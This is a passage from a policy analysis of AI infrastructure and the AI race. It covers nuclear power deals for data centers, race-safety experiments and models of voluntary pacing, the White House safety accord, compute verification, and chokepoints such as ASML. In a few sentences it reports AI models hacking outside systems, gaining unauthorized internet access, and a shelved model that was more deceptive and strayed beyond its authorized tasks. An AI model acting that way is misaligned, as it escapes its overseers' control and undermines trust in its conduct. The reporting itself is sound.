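|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Clinton | 1.12 GW | No, but may have prevented a closure | 2027 | Plant operating |
| Meta, Perry and Davis-Besse | 2.18 GW | No | December 2026 and December 2027 | Plants operating |
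| Meta, Vistra uprates | 0.43 GW | Yes | By 2034 | Planned (January) |
| Amazon, Susquehanna | 1.9 GW | No | Full volume by 2032 | Plant operating |
| Amazon, Vistra | 1.2 GW | No | 2027, full volume by 2032 | Contract signed (February) |
| Microsoft, Crane | 0.84 GW | Yes, a restart | 2027 | Environmental review done, license decisions pending |
| Google, Duane Arnold | 0.62 GW | Yes, a restart | Early 2029 | Loan completed, federal approval pending |
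| Google, Kairos | 0.5 GW | Yes | First 0.05 GW in 2030, the rest by 2035 | Construction permits granted (March) |
| Google, Elementl | 1.8 GW | Yes | 2035 | No reactor chosen (March) |
| Amazon, X-energy at Cascade | 0.32 GW | Yes | Mid-2030s | Planned (March); same design permitted in Texas |
| Meta, TerraPower | 2.8 GW | Yes | 2032–2035 | No site chosen (January); first plant of this design under construction |
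| Meta, Oklo | 1.2 GW | Yes | 2030–2034 | Planned (March) |

Pendleton and Schuessler's total of 13 GW leaves out Duane Arnold and Amazon's agreement with Vistra. They estimate that the 13 GW would generate about 102 TWh a year, which matches a capacity factor of 90 percent:

13 GW × 8,760 hours × 0.9 = 102 TWh

Their mid-range estimate for the expansion of US data centers is 560 TWh a year by 2035, so the deals would cover 18 percent of it. But that share includes reactors that already supply other customers, and reaching it would require every project to succeed. Without those reactors, about 7.9 GW remains, which would generate 62 TWh a year, or 11 percent of the expansion. Adding Duane Arnold raises the share to 12 percent.

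Very little of the new supply is due this decade. Crane, Duane Arnold and the first Kairos reactor would together supply 1.5 GW by the end of 2030. Even with every uprate finished early and one Oklo reactor running, the total would be 2 GW, or about 16 TWh a year. Smith and colleagues expect US data centers to use 457 TWh more in 2030 than in 2024, so new nuclear supply would meet less than 4 percent of that growth.

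### What Vogtle cost

The United States has completed very few reactors in recent decades. The latest two are Units 3 and 4 of the Vogtle plant in Georgia, and the second opened in 2024, seven years late. The US Energy Information Administration put their total cost at more than $30 billion, compared with an original estimate of $14 billion, an overrun of at least $16 billion. Pendleton and Schuessler cite the agency but write that the project finished more than $30 billion over budget, which was the agency's figure for the total cost. Some totals are closer to $35 billion because they include what the original contractor, Westinghouse, paid the owners to leave the project.

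Vogtle cost $30 billion for 2.2 GW, or about $13.6 billion per gigawatt. If the owner of an equally expensive plant had to recover 10 percent of its construction cost each year to repay lenders and investors, they would need about $173 per MWh at a 90 percent capacity factor, before paying for fuel and staff. Crane's owner would need about $24 on the same assumptions. Rabobank estimates that power from an onsite gas engine costs $107 per MWh, including fuel, so a new reactor would have to cost much less than Vogtle to compete on price.

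A hyperscaler could afford nuclear power even at $200 per MWh. A one-gigawatt AI site would then pay about $1.4 billion a year for electricity instead of the $590 million that Epoch AI assumes, which would raise its total yearly cost by about 10 percent. The bigger problem is delay, since Pendleton and Schuessler estimate that a reactor usually takes ten to fifteen years to go from first plans to operation, long enough for two sets of servers to wear out. A company that expects AI to surpass human researchers before 2030 gains little from a reactor due in 2035, except as insurance in case its forecast is wrong.

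Small reactors should be quicker to build, but they may not be cheaper at first. A small plant has less output over which to spread the cost of design, licensing and security. Building many units is supposed to lower the cost of each, but the first unit doesn't benefit from this. In an invented example where each doubling of the number built cuts the cost by 10 percent, the eighth reactor would cost 73 percent as much as the first and the sixty-fourth would cost 53 percent as much, so a manufacturer would need dozens of orders before its price fell by half.

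### Licensing, fuel, workers and waste

Licensing has become faster. An executive order of May 2025 required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, and in March 2026 the commission adopted rules written for advanced designs. It then issued the first US construction permit for a small modular reactor, for TVA's Clinch River project, after a 14-month review (NRC 2026). In November, the NRC (2026) described the Dow permit as its third for an advanced reactor that year.

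Both permits cover only construction, so Dow's plant still needs an operating license before it can load fuel. Even after a short review, building a plant can take years. TerraPower has its construction permit for Kemmerer, but it officially started building in April 2026 and expects to take about five years. The NRC has been working faster with fewer staff, and critics worry that cutting an agency already struggling to replace retiring experts could make reactors less safe. A serious mistake would also delay the companies much longer than a slow review would.

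Fuel shortages could delay some of the new designs even if regulators do not. Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that splits easily, and conventional reactors use fuel enriched to about 5 percent. TerraPower's reactors need high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which is enriched to between 5 and 20 percent. The United States makes little of it. In January 2026 the Department of Energy awarded $2.7 billion to expand enrichment for both conventional fuel and HALEU.

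HALEU also brings security risks that ordinary reactor fuel does not, because turning it into weapons material takes less work. Oklo plans to use fuel recovered from spent reactor fuel. This reprocessing can reduce the volume of waste, but it also yields material that a government or thief could use in a weapon. Pendleton and Schuessler found no sign in the technology companies' public statements that the companies had considered these risks.

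Nuclear construction requires experienced engineers, welders and inspectors, and several projects now need them at the same time. When Bechtel withdrew from TerraPower's Kemmerer project, it said that about 200 people would move to other nuclear projects, where demand for their skills was growing. TerraPower now has to rebuild part of its team in the middle of its first project.

Four decades of federal policy have failed to give the United States a permanent repository for nuclear waste, so spent fuel sits in temporary storage at 79 sites in 39 states. The lack of a repository has not stopped existing plants from running, so it is unlikely to delay the companies' projects much. But the fuel stays dangerous for thousands of years, long after a 20- or 25-year power purchase agreement ends, and Pendleton and Schuessler think the buyers' shareholders are unlikely to pay for its disposal.

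### Who would order a series of reactors

New reactors have better prospects than at any time in decades. Utilities used to build them without knowing whether enough customers would want the power 15 years later, but now some of the world's richest companies are offering to buy it for 20 years or more. Meta says its contracts give developers the "business certainty" they need to raise capital. Public support has also recovered. In 2025, 61 percent of Americans favored nuclear power, one point below the record set before the Fukushima accident in Japan.

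The federal government also requested $30 billion of new lending authority in its 2026 budget, mainly for nuclear power, the grid and other firm generation. It wants ten large reactors under construction by 2030 and has announced an $80 billion partnership with Westinghouse to deploy AP1000 reactors and a smaller version, the AP300. American builders can learn from the mistakes they made on Vogtle's new units, which are also AP1000s. Ten more would add about 11 GW of capacity and supply about 87 TWh a year, more than all the new supply in Pendleton and Schuessler's count.

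If the $80 billion were to pay for all ten reactors, they would have to cost about $7 billion per gigawatt, roughly half as much as Vogtle. Even reactors that met the target of starting construction by 2030 would probably open in the mid-2030s or later. The government's longer-term goal of quadrupling US nuclear capacity to 400 GW by 2050 would require about 12 GW of new reactors every year from 2026, whereas Vogtle's 2.2 GW took about 15 years to build.

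Pendleton and Schuessler reply that the technology companies want to be customers. None has financed a series of identical reactors, the kind of order that would justify building a factory. Most terms of the partnerships are secret, but the companies generally seem to contribute modest sums, help with sites or promise to buy power once a reactor works. Microsoft said in 2024 that it had no intention of owning power plants. It has worked with Google and the steelmaker Nucor to combine their demand, which could make a large order easier to assemble but has not yet produced one.

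The amounts invested support this reading. Amazon was one of several investors in X-energy's $700 million financing, and the whole sum is only slightly more than Amazon's capital expenditure for one day in 2026, about $600 million. X-energy hopes to have more than 5 GW of projects by 2039. That would take over 60 of its reactors, perhaps enough to lower the price substantially, but the Cascade plan covers only four at first. The hyperscalers have also divided their support among several designs, so no developer gets as much practice as it would if they all ordered its reactor.

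Pendleton and Schuessler attribute the companies' caution partly to borrowing for data centers, which leaves less cash for long-term bets, but this explains only some of it. Ten reactors at Vogtle's price would cost about $150 billion, or $15 billion a year over ten years. That is about 2 percent of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend in 2026. The companies could afford this, but accelerators bought with the same money would start bringing in revenue within months.

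The dispute is about who pays if construction goes wrong. A PPA guarantees that somebody will buy the electricity, but the buyer normally pays nothing until the plant delivers. If a developer signs at $100 per MWh and the reactor costs twice as much as planned, the developer takes the loss or abandons the project, and the technology company buys its power elsewhere. A contract with Meta therefore does not remove lenders' main worry about a design that nobody has built. A hyperscaler could remove much of that worry by paying for part of the construction in advance or agreeing to share any overrun. Georgia's electricity customers paid much of the extra cost at Vogtle, and the federal government could bear a large part of the risk for the Westinghouse fleet.

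## What the race does to safety, and whether companies can slow down

Armstrong, Gan and Tan all assume that a company under pressure from rivals will trade some safety for speed. Experiments with people support part of that assumption. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies developing a technology. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and earned more points. A race lasted nine rounds on average, and nobody knew which round would be the last.

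The player in front at the end won a prize of 100 points, and tied players split it. A winner who had played unsafe could still lose everything. The chance of this rose in proportion to the share of rounds the winner had played unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. In a nine-round race with a maximum of 60 percent, two players who always play safe end with 59 points each, while two who always play unsafe can expect about 27 each. A player who stays safe against an unsafe rival gets about 5.

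Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions before the experiment, and both failed. People did not play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. (The group with a 10 percent maximum came later and was not part of the registered test.) One reason may be that a single unsafe move in nine rounds is enough to beat a rival who always plays safe, and the chance of a setback is then only 7 percent in the 60 percent group and 10 percent in the 90 percent group.

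They then looked for patterns they had not predicted, in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that players imitated their rivals. When a player had just played safe and was level with the rival, the odds of an unsafe choice were 80 to 90 percent higher if the rival had just played unsafe. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both had played safe, each step a player was ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by 21 to 26 percent, but this result was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the analysis. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimated effect was the opposite, with a larger lead raising the odds.

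Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how people would have behaved without one. The results are therefore better evidence that unsafe behavior spreads between competitors than that competition causes it. The risks participants took could also hurt only themselves, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone.

In August, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, repeated the game with language models as players (*Humans Are More Diverse*, 2026). Over the first five rounds, people made the unsafe choice 56 percent of the time. The seven models ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent.

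These rates are weak evidence of how safe the models are, because a model can choose a move without keeping track of the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on a small model outside the seven, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. Instructions also affected the choices. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano played unsafe in 20 percent of its decisions when leading and 33 percent when last, a pattern much like people's. When the prompt described its executive as fond of risk, it played unsafe more often when leading (63 percent) than when last (50 percent). If a company lets AI agents make competitive decisions, a sentence in the prompt could therefore determine whether they act hastily or cautiously.

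### What the companies have done

Some companies' safety rules allow for the kind of imitation seen in the experiment. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework let the company relax its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, say so publicly and judge that relaxing the requirements would not add much to the danger. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework said that the company's use of its protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. This reasoning makes sense for one company, because holding back a model protects people less once an equally dangerous one is available. But if every developer follows it, safeguards across the industry can fall to the level of the least careful developer's.

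According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the New York Times reported on September 29 that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

OpenAI has also stopped work voluntarily. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026) reports that on August 18 the company announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. From September 20 to October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves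 as its developers intend. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) adds that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

OpenAI paused while its rivals kept working, which does not fit a simple account of the race. But each pause lasted two weeks or less, and the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. A leading company can evidently withstand a delay of weeks, but no frontier developer is known to have stopped for months.

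Investors may make longer pauses harder. Basu reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests he expects public shareholders to resist such decisions. OpenAI was also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and those investors will want growth too.

### When two firms would slow down without a government

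In Gan's model, each lab chooses its speed once. Real companies can change speed at any time and can make their restraint depend on a rival's. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two profit-seeking firms with these options would hold back voluntarily.

Each firm advances its capability at a speed between zero and one. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, which is less than one. There is no danger while the leading firm's capability stays within the level that safety knowledge covers. Above that level, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. A firm paces when it advances at speed g, the same speed as safety knowledge.

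Suppose both firms have advanced as far as they safely can, and that going further brings a constant disaster rate. If both race, their profits grow faster than if both pace, by (1 − g)(α − β). When the disaster rate is below this amount, both firms do better by racing, and no agreement to pace can last. A firm that slows down alone gives up more growth, (1 − g)α, because its rival keeps racing. When the disaster rate is between these two values, both firms would prefer to pace, but each will race if it expects the other to. When the rate is above the higher value, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so endless racing is no longer stable.

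The table shows the yearly chance of disaster that separates these cases, using invented values of 0.4 for α and 0.2 for β. With these values, profits grow by about 22 percent a year if both firms race.

| Speed of safety research | Pacing cannot last | Racing or pacing can last | Endless racing cannot last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of full speed | Below 10% | 10–18% | Above 18% |
| 80% of full speed | Below 4% | 4–8% | Above 8% |

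Faster safety research makes pacing easier because firms give up less growth to keep their capabilities level with safety. But this works only if capabilities start close enough to the safe level. If they are already far ahead, firms would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up, so they keep racing.

In the middle range, the gain from racing can be small. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns only 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start. A modest penalty for racing could lead it to slow down instead.

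Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. Suppose each firm can see only the models its rival has released, and a model stays secret for six months. If safety advances at half speed, a firm that secretly races for those six months gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival can respond. With the values above and a discount rate of 30 percent a year, firms facing a yearly disaster risk of 10.4 percent can sustain pacing only if models stay secret for about six months or less. At a risk of 14 percent, the limit is about three years. Secrecy therefore threatens pacing most when the risk is barely high enough to justify restraint. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as the research group METR, could reveal progress before models are released.

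The model has only two firms, and they agree on how dangerous their systems are, while real developers disagree. If one of five companies thought the yearly risk was 2 percent, it would probably race, and the other four would have much less reason to hold back.

### Who wants to slow down

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. It had 1,386 signatures by September 13, according to Fudenberg and Koh. The letter asks for the means to slow down later, which is easier to support than slowing down now.

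In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slowing capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. They give up little by saying this while no rule binds them, but firms in the middle range of the model would also behave this way, preferring a joint slowdown and refusing to go first.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes legislation for frontier developers. The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. The evaluators would directly address the secrecy problem. The wait is much shorter than the 12-month delay in Gan's model, which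 still left a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge fits another Anthropic proposal better. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that the bill would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if it proved an imminent catastrophic risk in court. Anthropic promised to reword the part on state laws. Large companies can also afford mandatory testing more easily than small ones, but the waiting period would set back the leading companies most, including Anthropic.

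Mark Zuckerberg thinks competition and liability already give companies enough reason to build safely. The experiment is weak evidence against this, because raising the players' own risk from 60 to 90 percent had no detectable effect. Zuckerberg has also argued that a developer that withholds compute from a self-improving system will fall behind. That is a good objection to one company slowing down by itself. A rule for all American developers would answer it, except that they could still fall behind Chinese developers.

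Members of Congress had put forward three major AI proposals by early December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), and none is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. Only the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

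Companies that agreed on a pace for AI research could violate competition law, which generally forbids rivals from jointly restricting output. Gan thinks regulators should treat such agreements differently from agreements on prices, but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless.

### The White House accord

The companies' one joint commitment avoids the question of speed. President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026, together with leaders of Nvidia and five frontier developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not take part. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

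1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also keep models from hacking other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the other three and receives their reports.

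The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They write that they are "committed to doing this" and that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The accord has no penalties and no limit on how fast anyone develops AI, so Gan expects that it won't change the race. Trump called it morally binding. Amodei called it "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

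Audits could still catch some dangerous failures, particularly where managers have ignored warnings from their own staff. They would do more to slow the race if rivals could see the results, but the accord does not require companies to publish them. The White House was also keeping a separate voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models confidential, and on September 9, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish it.

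On the day he and AI CEOs signed a voluntary safety pact, Trump repeated his support for rapid data center construction, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Voters may be less keen. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 55 percent of Americans said it would be good to slow AI development, and 73 percent worried that the companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

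### Rivalry with China

An American law would not bind Chinese developers. If the leading American developer were six months ahead and dropped to half speed while its Chinese rival continued at full speed, its lead would last a year. This is a reason to limit how long the United States slows down alone, but only a weak reason to oppose a delay of 60 to 90 days.

The lead may also last longer than the example suggests. Chinese developers have ample electricity but too few advanced chips, and some of their progress comes from training on the outputs of American models. If American models improved more slowly, Chinese developers would have less to copy. Neither effect is well measured, and a slowdown that came with looser export controls could shorten the lead.

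The United States and China have begun talks on AI, but the talks have not dealt with the speed of its development. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements.

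An incident channel is useful because each side learns about failures the other might otherwise hide. A joint slowdown would require far more disclosure, since each government would need to know before release what the other's laboratories were training. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the two countries, and the results on secrecy seem to apply best.

### Contracts that companies must pay at any speed

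The companies have also promised to buy enormous amounts of equipment and power. Alphabet's purchase commitments total $924 billion. Slowing research would not cancel these contracts, or the minimum payments for grid capacity that states such as Ohio require.

But the machines these contracts pay for can do other work. A racing lab in Gan's model keeps 45 percent of its compute for customers. If it halved its 50 percent research share and gave the rest to customers, it would have 56 percent more computing to sell. Microsoft said in October that demand for its cloud still exceeded supply, so customers would buy at least some of that capacity. A pause in research need not leave the servers idle. Leaving a gigawatt of them completely idle for 90 days would cost about $2.1 billion at Epoch AI's rates.

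Rivalry can deter companies from even a short slowdown. The contracts become a bigger obstacle if the slowdown lasts several years. The companies ordered this capacity because they expected much better models to bring in much more revenue. If models stopped improving, customers might not need all of it, and prices could fall. OpenAI and Anthropic would suffer first.

### Data centers as a brake

A slowdown that depends on trust would be fragile, so some proposals regulate computing hardware, which is harder to hide than research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants to prevent superintelligence until developers can build it safely, and its *Summary* (2026) describes a treaty it has drafted. The treaty's first article, modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, bans developing superintelligence. The draft also sets thresholds for training runs based on how many calculations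 they use.

Outsiders can verify some of this. A gigawatt site needs land, cooling equipment and a large power supply, all of which show up in satellite images or permits. The sites Epoch AI tracks this way probably hold only about half of the world's AI compute. Governments with access to utility and chip sales records could find many of the other sites.

People can't tell what a data center's chips are doing by looking at the building. Abilene has the computing power of about a million Nvidia H100s, each capable of roughly 10^15 calculations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, the site could perform 10^25 calculations in about seven hours. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training passes that level. One percent of the site could do the same number of calculations in a month while the rest served customers. Training causes sudden swings in power use that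 a meter might detect, but batteries can smooth them out. Enforcing a limit on training runs would therefore require inspectors or monitoring equipment inside the data centers.

A limit on the size of each site would be easier to check but would restrict little. The largest training run that outsiders can estimate needed just over 100 MW, so a cap of one gigawatt per site would not have affected it. Developers could also split larger runs across several sites.

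A limit on total capacity looks more promising. In Gan's model, if compute stopped growing at the start of the takeoff and the labs still spent half of it on capability research, they would finish in about 32 months instead of 18. That is slightly longer than under Gan's common rule with a 12-month limit on delay, and regulators would not have to check how each lab divided its chips. They would have to check both for new buildings and for new accelerators in existing ones, because replacing old chips with better ones adds compute without using more power. Better software would also keep reducing the compute needed for a given result, so a fixed limit would gradually lose its effect.

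Such a freeze would also stop companies from adding capacity for customers, so it would cost them more than a limit on research alone. A government that froze capacity by itself would give up part of its lead, so it would probably want China to accept the same limit and inspections. Nothing the two governments announced in 2026 comes close to such an agreement.

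## Smaller countries as suppliers of machines, chips, power and sites

Only the United States and China could make a freeze on computing capacity work, because they have most of it. Other countries can neither set the pace of the race nor afford to match it. People who advise their governments often recommend finding a niche, and the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Competing at the frontier costs more than a smaller country can spend.
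2. The leading powers still depend on other countries for machines, parts, power and customers.
3. A country that supplies something they cannot easily get elsewhere can exchange it for income, access to the best models and some influence. A weaker copy of their AI industry would give it little to exchange.

A smaller country should therefore spend its money on being needed at one point instead of competing for the largest models.

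No European government can match the total spending of the big American AI companies. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) compares the more than $700 billion that five of these companies may invest in 2026 with the European Union's program for AI "gigafactories", which are large shared computing centers. The EU hopes to combine up to €10 billion of public money with at least €20 billion from private investors, about $35 billion in all. At Epoch AI's figure of $44 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for 0.8 GW across as many as seven sites, which is less than Amazon's New Carlisle campus alone. A single national model, however, would cost far less than many data centers.

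Brookings also supports the second premise. Europe, Japan and South Korea supply lithography machines, optics, chip materials and memory that the American industry depends on. The third premise is doubtful, because earning money from a scarce product is much easier than getting influence or access in return for it.

### Four strategies, and the case for holding a bottleneck

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes four strategies for countries that want some control over the AI they use.

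| Strategy | What the country does | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialize | Becomes hard to replace in one part of the supply chain | Netherlands, Taiwan | Needs large investment and a good guess about what will stay scarce |
| Align | Commits to the United States or China in return for access | United Arab Emirates | Has little room to maneuver if its partner's priorities change |
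| Share | Pools money, rules and purchasing with other countries | European Union | Works only if the members agree and keep to the agreement |
| Hedge | Buys from several suppliers and builds its own systems where independence matters most | Japan, Singapore | Needs a lot of expertise and may make every supplier suspicious |

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, explains why specializing in a niche might pay better as AI improves. If intelligence becomes cheap, anything that still limits its use becomes more valuable. Some of these bottlenecks are upstream of the models, such as lithography machines and industrial data. Others are downstream, where someone has to turn a model's output into a physical product, for example by manufacturing a vaccine it designed.

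Leicht advises governments to choose a sector that is not itself AI, that limits how quickly AI affects the real world, and that matters to the rivalry between the United States and China. He says they should modernize that sector within months, borrowing if necessary, and then bargain for chips, models and military protection. He expects the terms to get worse as AI becomes more important. Leicht argues in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that a country is in a weaker position if it builds its own second-best AI supply chain, because the leaders already have a better one and would not trade anything for it.

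### Why nobody can copy ASML

The Dutch company ASML is the usual example of success in a niche. A chip consists of many patterned layers. A lithography machine prints each layer by projecting light onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating, and shorter wavelengths print finer patterns. ASML's deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines use light of 193 nanometers. Its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometers, and chipmakers use them to make the most advanced chips, including leading AI accelerators. Nikon also makes DUV immersion machines, but only ASML makes EUV machines.

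Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints* describes what a competitor to ASML would have to reproduce. ASML's machines make EUV light by hitting droplets of tin with a laser 50,000 times a second, which heats them to 220,000 degrees Celsius. The light source has more than 450,000 components. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine guides it through a vacuum with mirrors made of hundreds of layers, each nanometers thick. Only the German company Zeiss makes these mirrors. ASML's engineers also work beside the machines in customers' factories, and they can learn some repairs only by doing them. Canon has spent years on an alternative that stamps patterns onto the wafer, but the stamps wear out.

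Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can't keep up* (2026) reports €11.7 billion of sales in the third quarter. ASML (2026) had capacity for around 65 standard EUV machines in 2026 and planned to increase this by 30 percent, to about 85, for 2027. By October the company expected demand to exceed its planned capacity in both 2027 and 2028, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). Much of the money stays in the region, since most of the €16 billion ASML spent on suppliers in 2024 went to the Netherlands and the rest of the EU.

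The Dutch and US governments both control what ASML can export. The Dutch government issues the licenses under an EU regulation on goods with both civilian and military uses. In principle, officials judge each application on its merits and treat all countries alike, according to *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma, 2026), a record of a Dutch lawmaker's questions and the trade minister's answers. ASML makes EUV machines under a license from the US Department of Energy, and its subsidiary Cymer builds the light sources in San Diego. Under the foreign direct product rule, the US government can restrict goods made abroad with American technology or software, so it can forbid a sale that the Dutch government would allow.

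### How much influence ASML gives the Netherlands

From 2022 to 2024, the United States pressed the Netherlands to stop selling DUV immersion machines to China. Dylan, who previously worked at the UK AI Security Institute, interviewed former senior officials from both governments to find out whether control of ASML had helped the Dutch.

In October 2022 the United States restricted its own chip equipment makers' sales to China, a step that a senior American official called a "down payment" on Dutch cooperation. The two governments reached a deal in January 2023, but the Dutch controls did not come until June, and the Dutch equipment maker ASML got licenses to keep shipping some machines to China until January 2024. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023.

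The interviews suggest that the United States would not have adopted its October controls unless it had expected them to slow Chinese chipmaking, and that it had agreed the later timetable with the Netherlands in advance. The Dutch government canceled some licenses soon after Washington learned how many machines ASML was shipping. American officials could have used the foreign direct product rule from the start, but held back mainly because President Biden wanted to work with allies. None of the former US officials interviewed mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation.

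This is good evidence about how the Americans saw the negotiation, but the Dutch never threatened to withhold EUV machines, so nobody knows how they would have reacted. A threat would have been hard to believe, because stopping deliveries would ruin ASML as well as badly hurt American chip designers, and the United States could cut off the machines' light sources or retaliate over trade and defense.

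Dylan concludes that a smaller country has real leverage over a larger power only if three conditions hold. The smaller country controls something the larger power can't easily replace, the larger power would lose more if supply stopped, and the smaller country can survive retaliation for as long as the dispute lasts. The Netherlands clearly meets only the first.

The MATCH Act, introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would give allies 150 days to adopt American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). If they refused, the US Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment. The bill would therefore remove the discretion that Biden's officials used in the Netherlands' favor. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* names ASML and Japan's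 Nikon and Canon as the bill's main targets.

The Dutch government and parliament have both objected to the MATCH Act, the US bill to curb ASML's sales. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma said on November 26 that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). In early December, when supporters hoped to attach the bill to the annual defense bill, the Dutch parliament wrote to Congress urging it to reconsider (The Hague Insider, 2026, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*). If the bill becomes law, the Dutch government plans to consider countermeasures with the EU and ask Washington not to enforce it, according to a Chinese state newspaper citing Reuters (Ma, 2026, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*).

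ASML could survive the law. It expects China to provide about 20 percent of its 2026 sales, down from 33 percent in 2025. At the third-quarter rate, those sales would be worth roughly €2.3 billion a quarter, and customers elsewhere would probably buy some of the machines China could not. The longer-term danger is that China learns to do without ASML. The company's finance chief, Roger Dassen, says that restrictions push Chinese rivals to develop their own tools faster. He has an interest in saying so, but the effect is plausible. If he is right, the United States could weaken a Dutch monopoly over Dutch objections.

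The Netherlands' best reply is to act through the EU, which could withstand American retaliation much longer than one country could. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj suggests that smaller countries go further, pool the bottlenecks they control and negotiate jointly for access to frontier models. Brookings warns against using these supplies to apply pressure, since this would invite the confrontation that smaller countries want to avoid. A coalition would also have to persuade the Netherlands to risk its most valuable company for the benefit of countries with less to lose.

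### Taiwan's factories and South Korea's memory

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the world's largest foundry, a company that makes chips for other companies, such as Nvidia. Its competitors also buy ASML's machines, so the machines alone don't explain its lead. A leading-edge chip goes through hundreds of production steps, and a small error in any of them can spoil it. TSMC has decades of practice at finding and removing these errors.

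Suppose, using invented figures, that a wafer costs $20,000 to process and has room for 60 accelerators. If 80 percent of them work, each good chip costs about $417. A competitor with the same machines but less practice might get only 40 percent to work, so it would pay $833 per good chip and need twice as many wafers to fill the same order. Customers also design their chips for one company's process, so switching means redesigning the chip. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* predicts that this part of the supply chain will stay concentrated.

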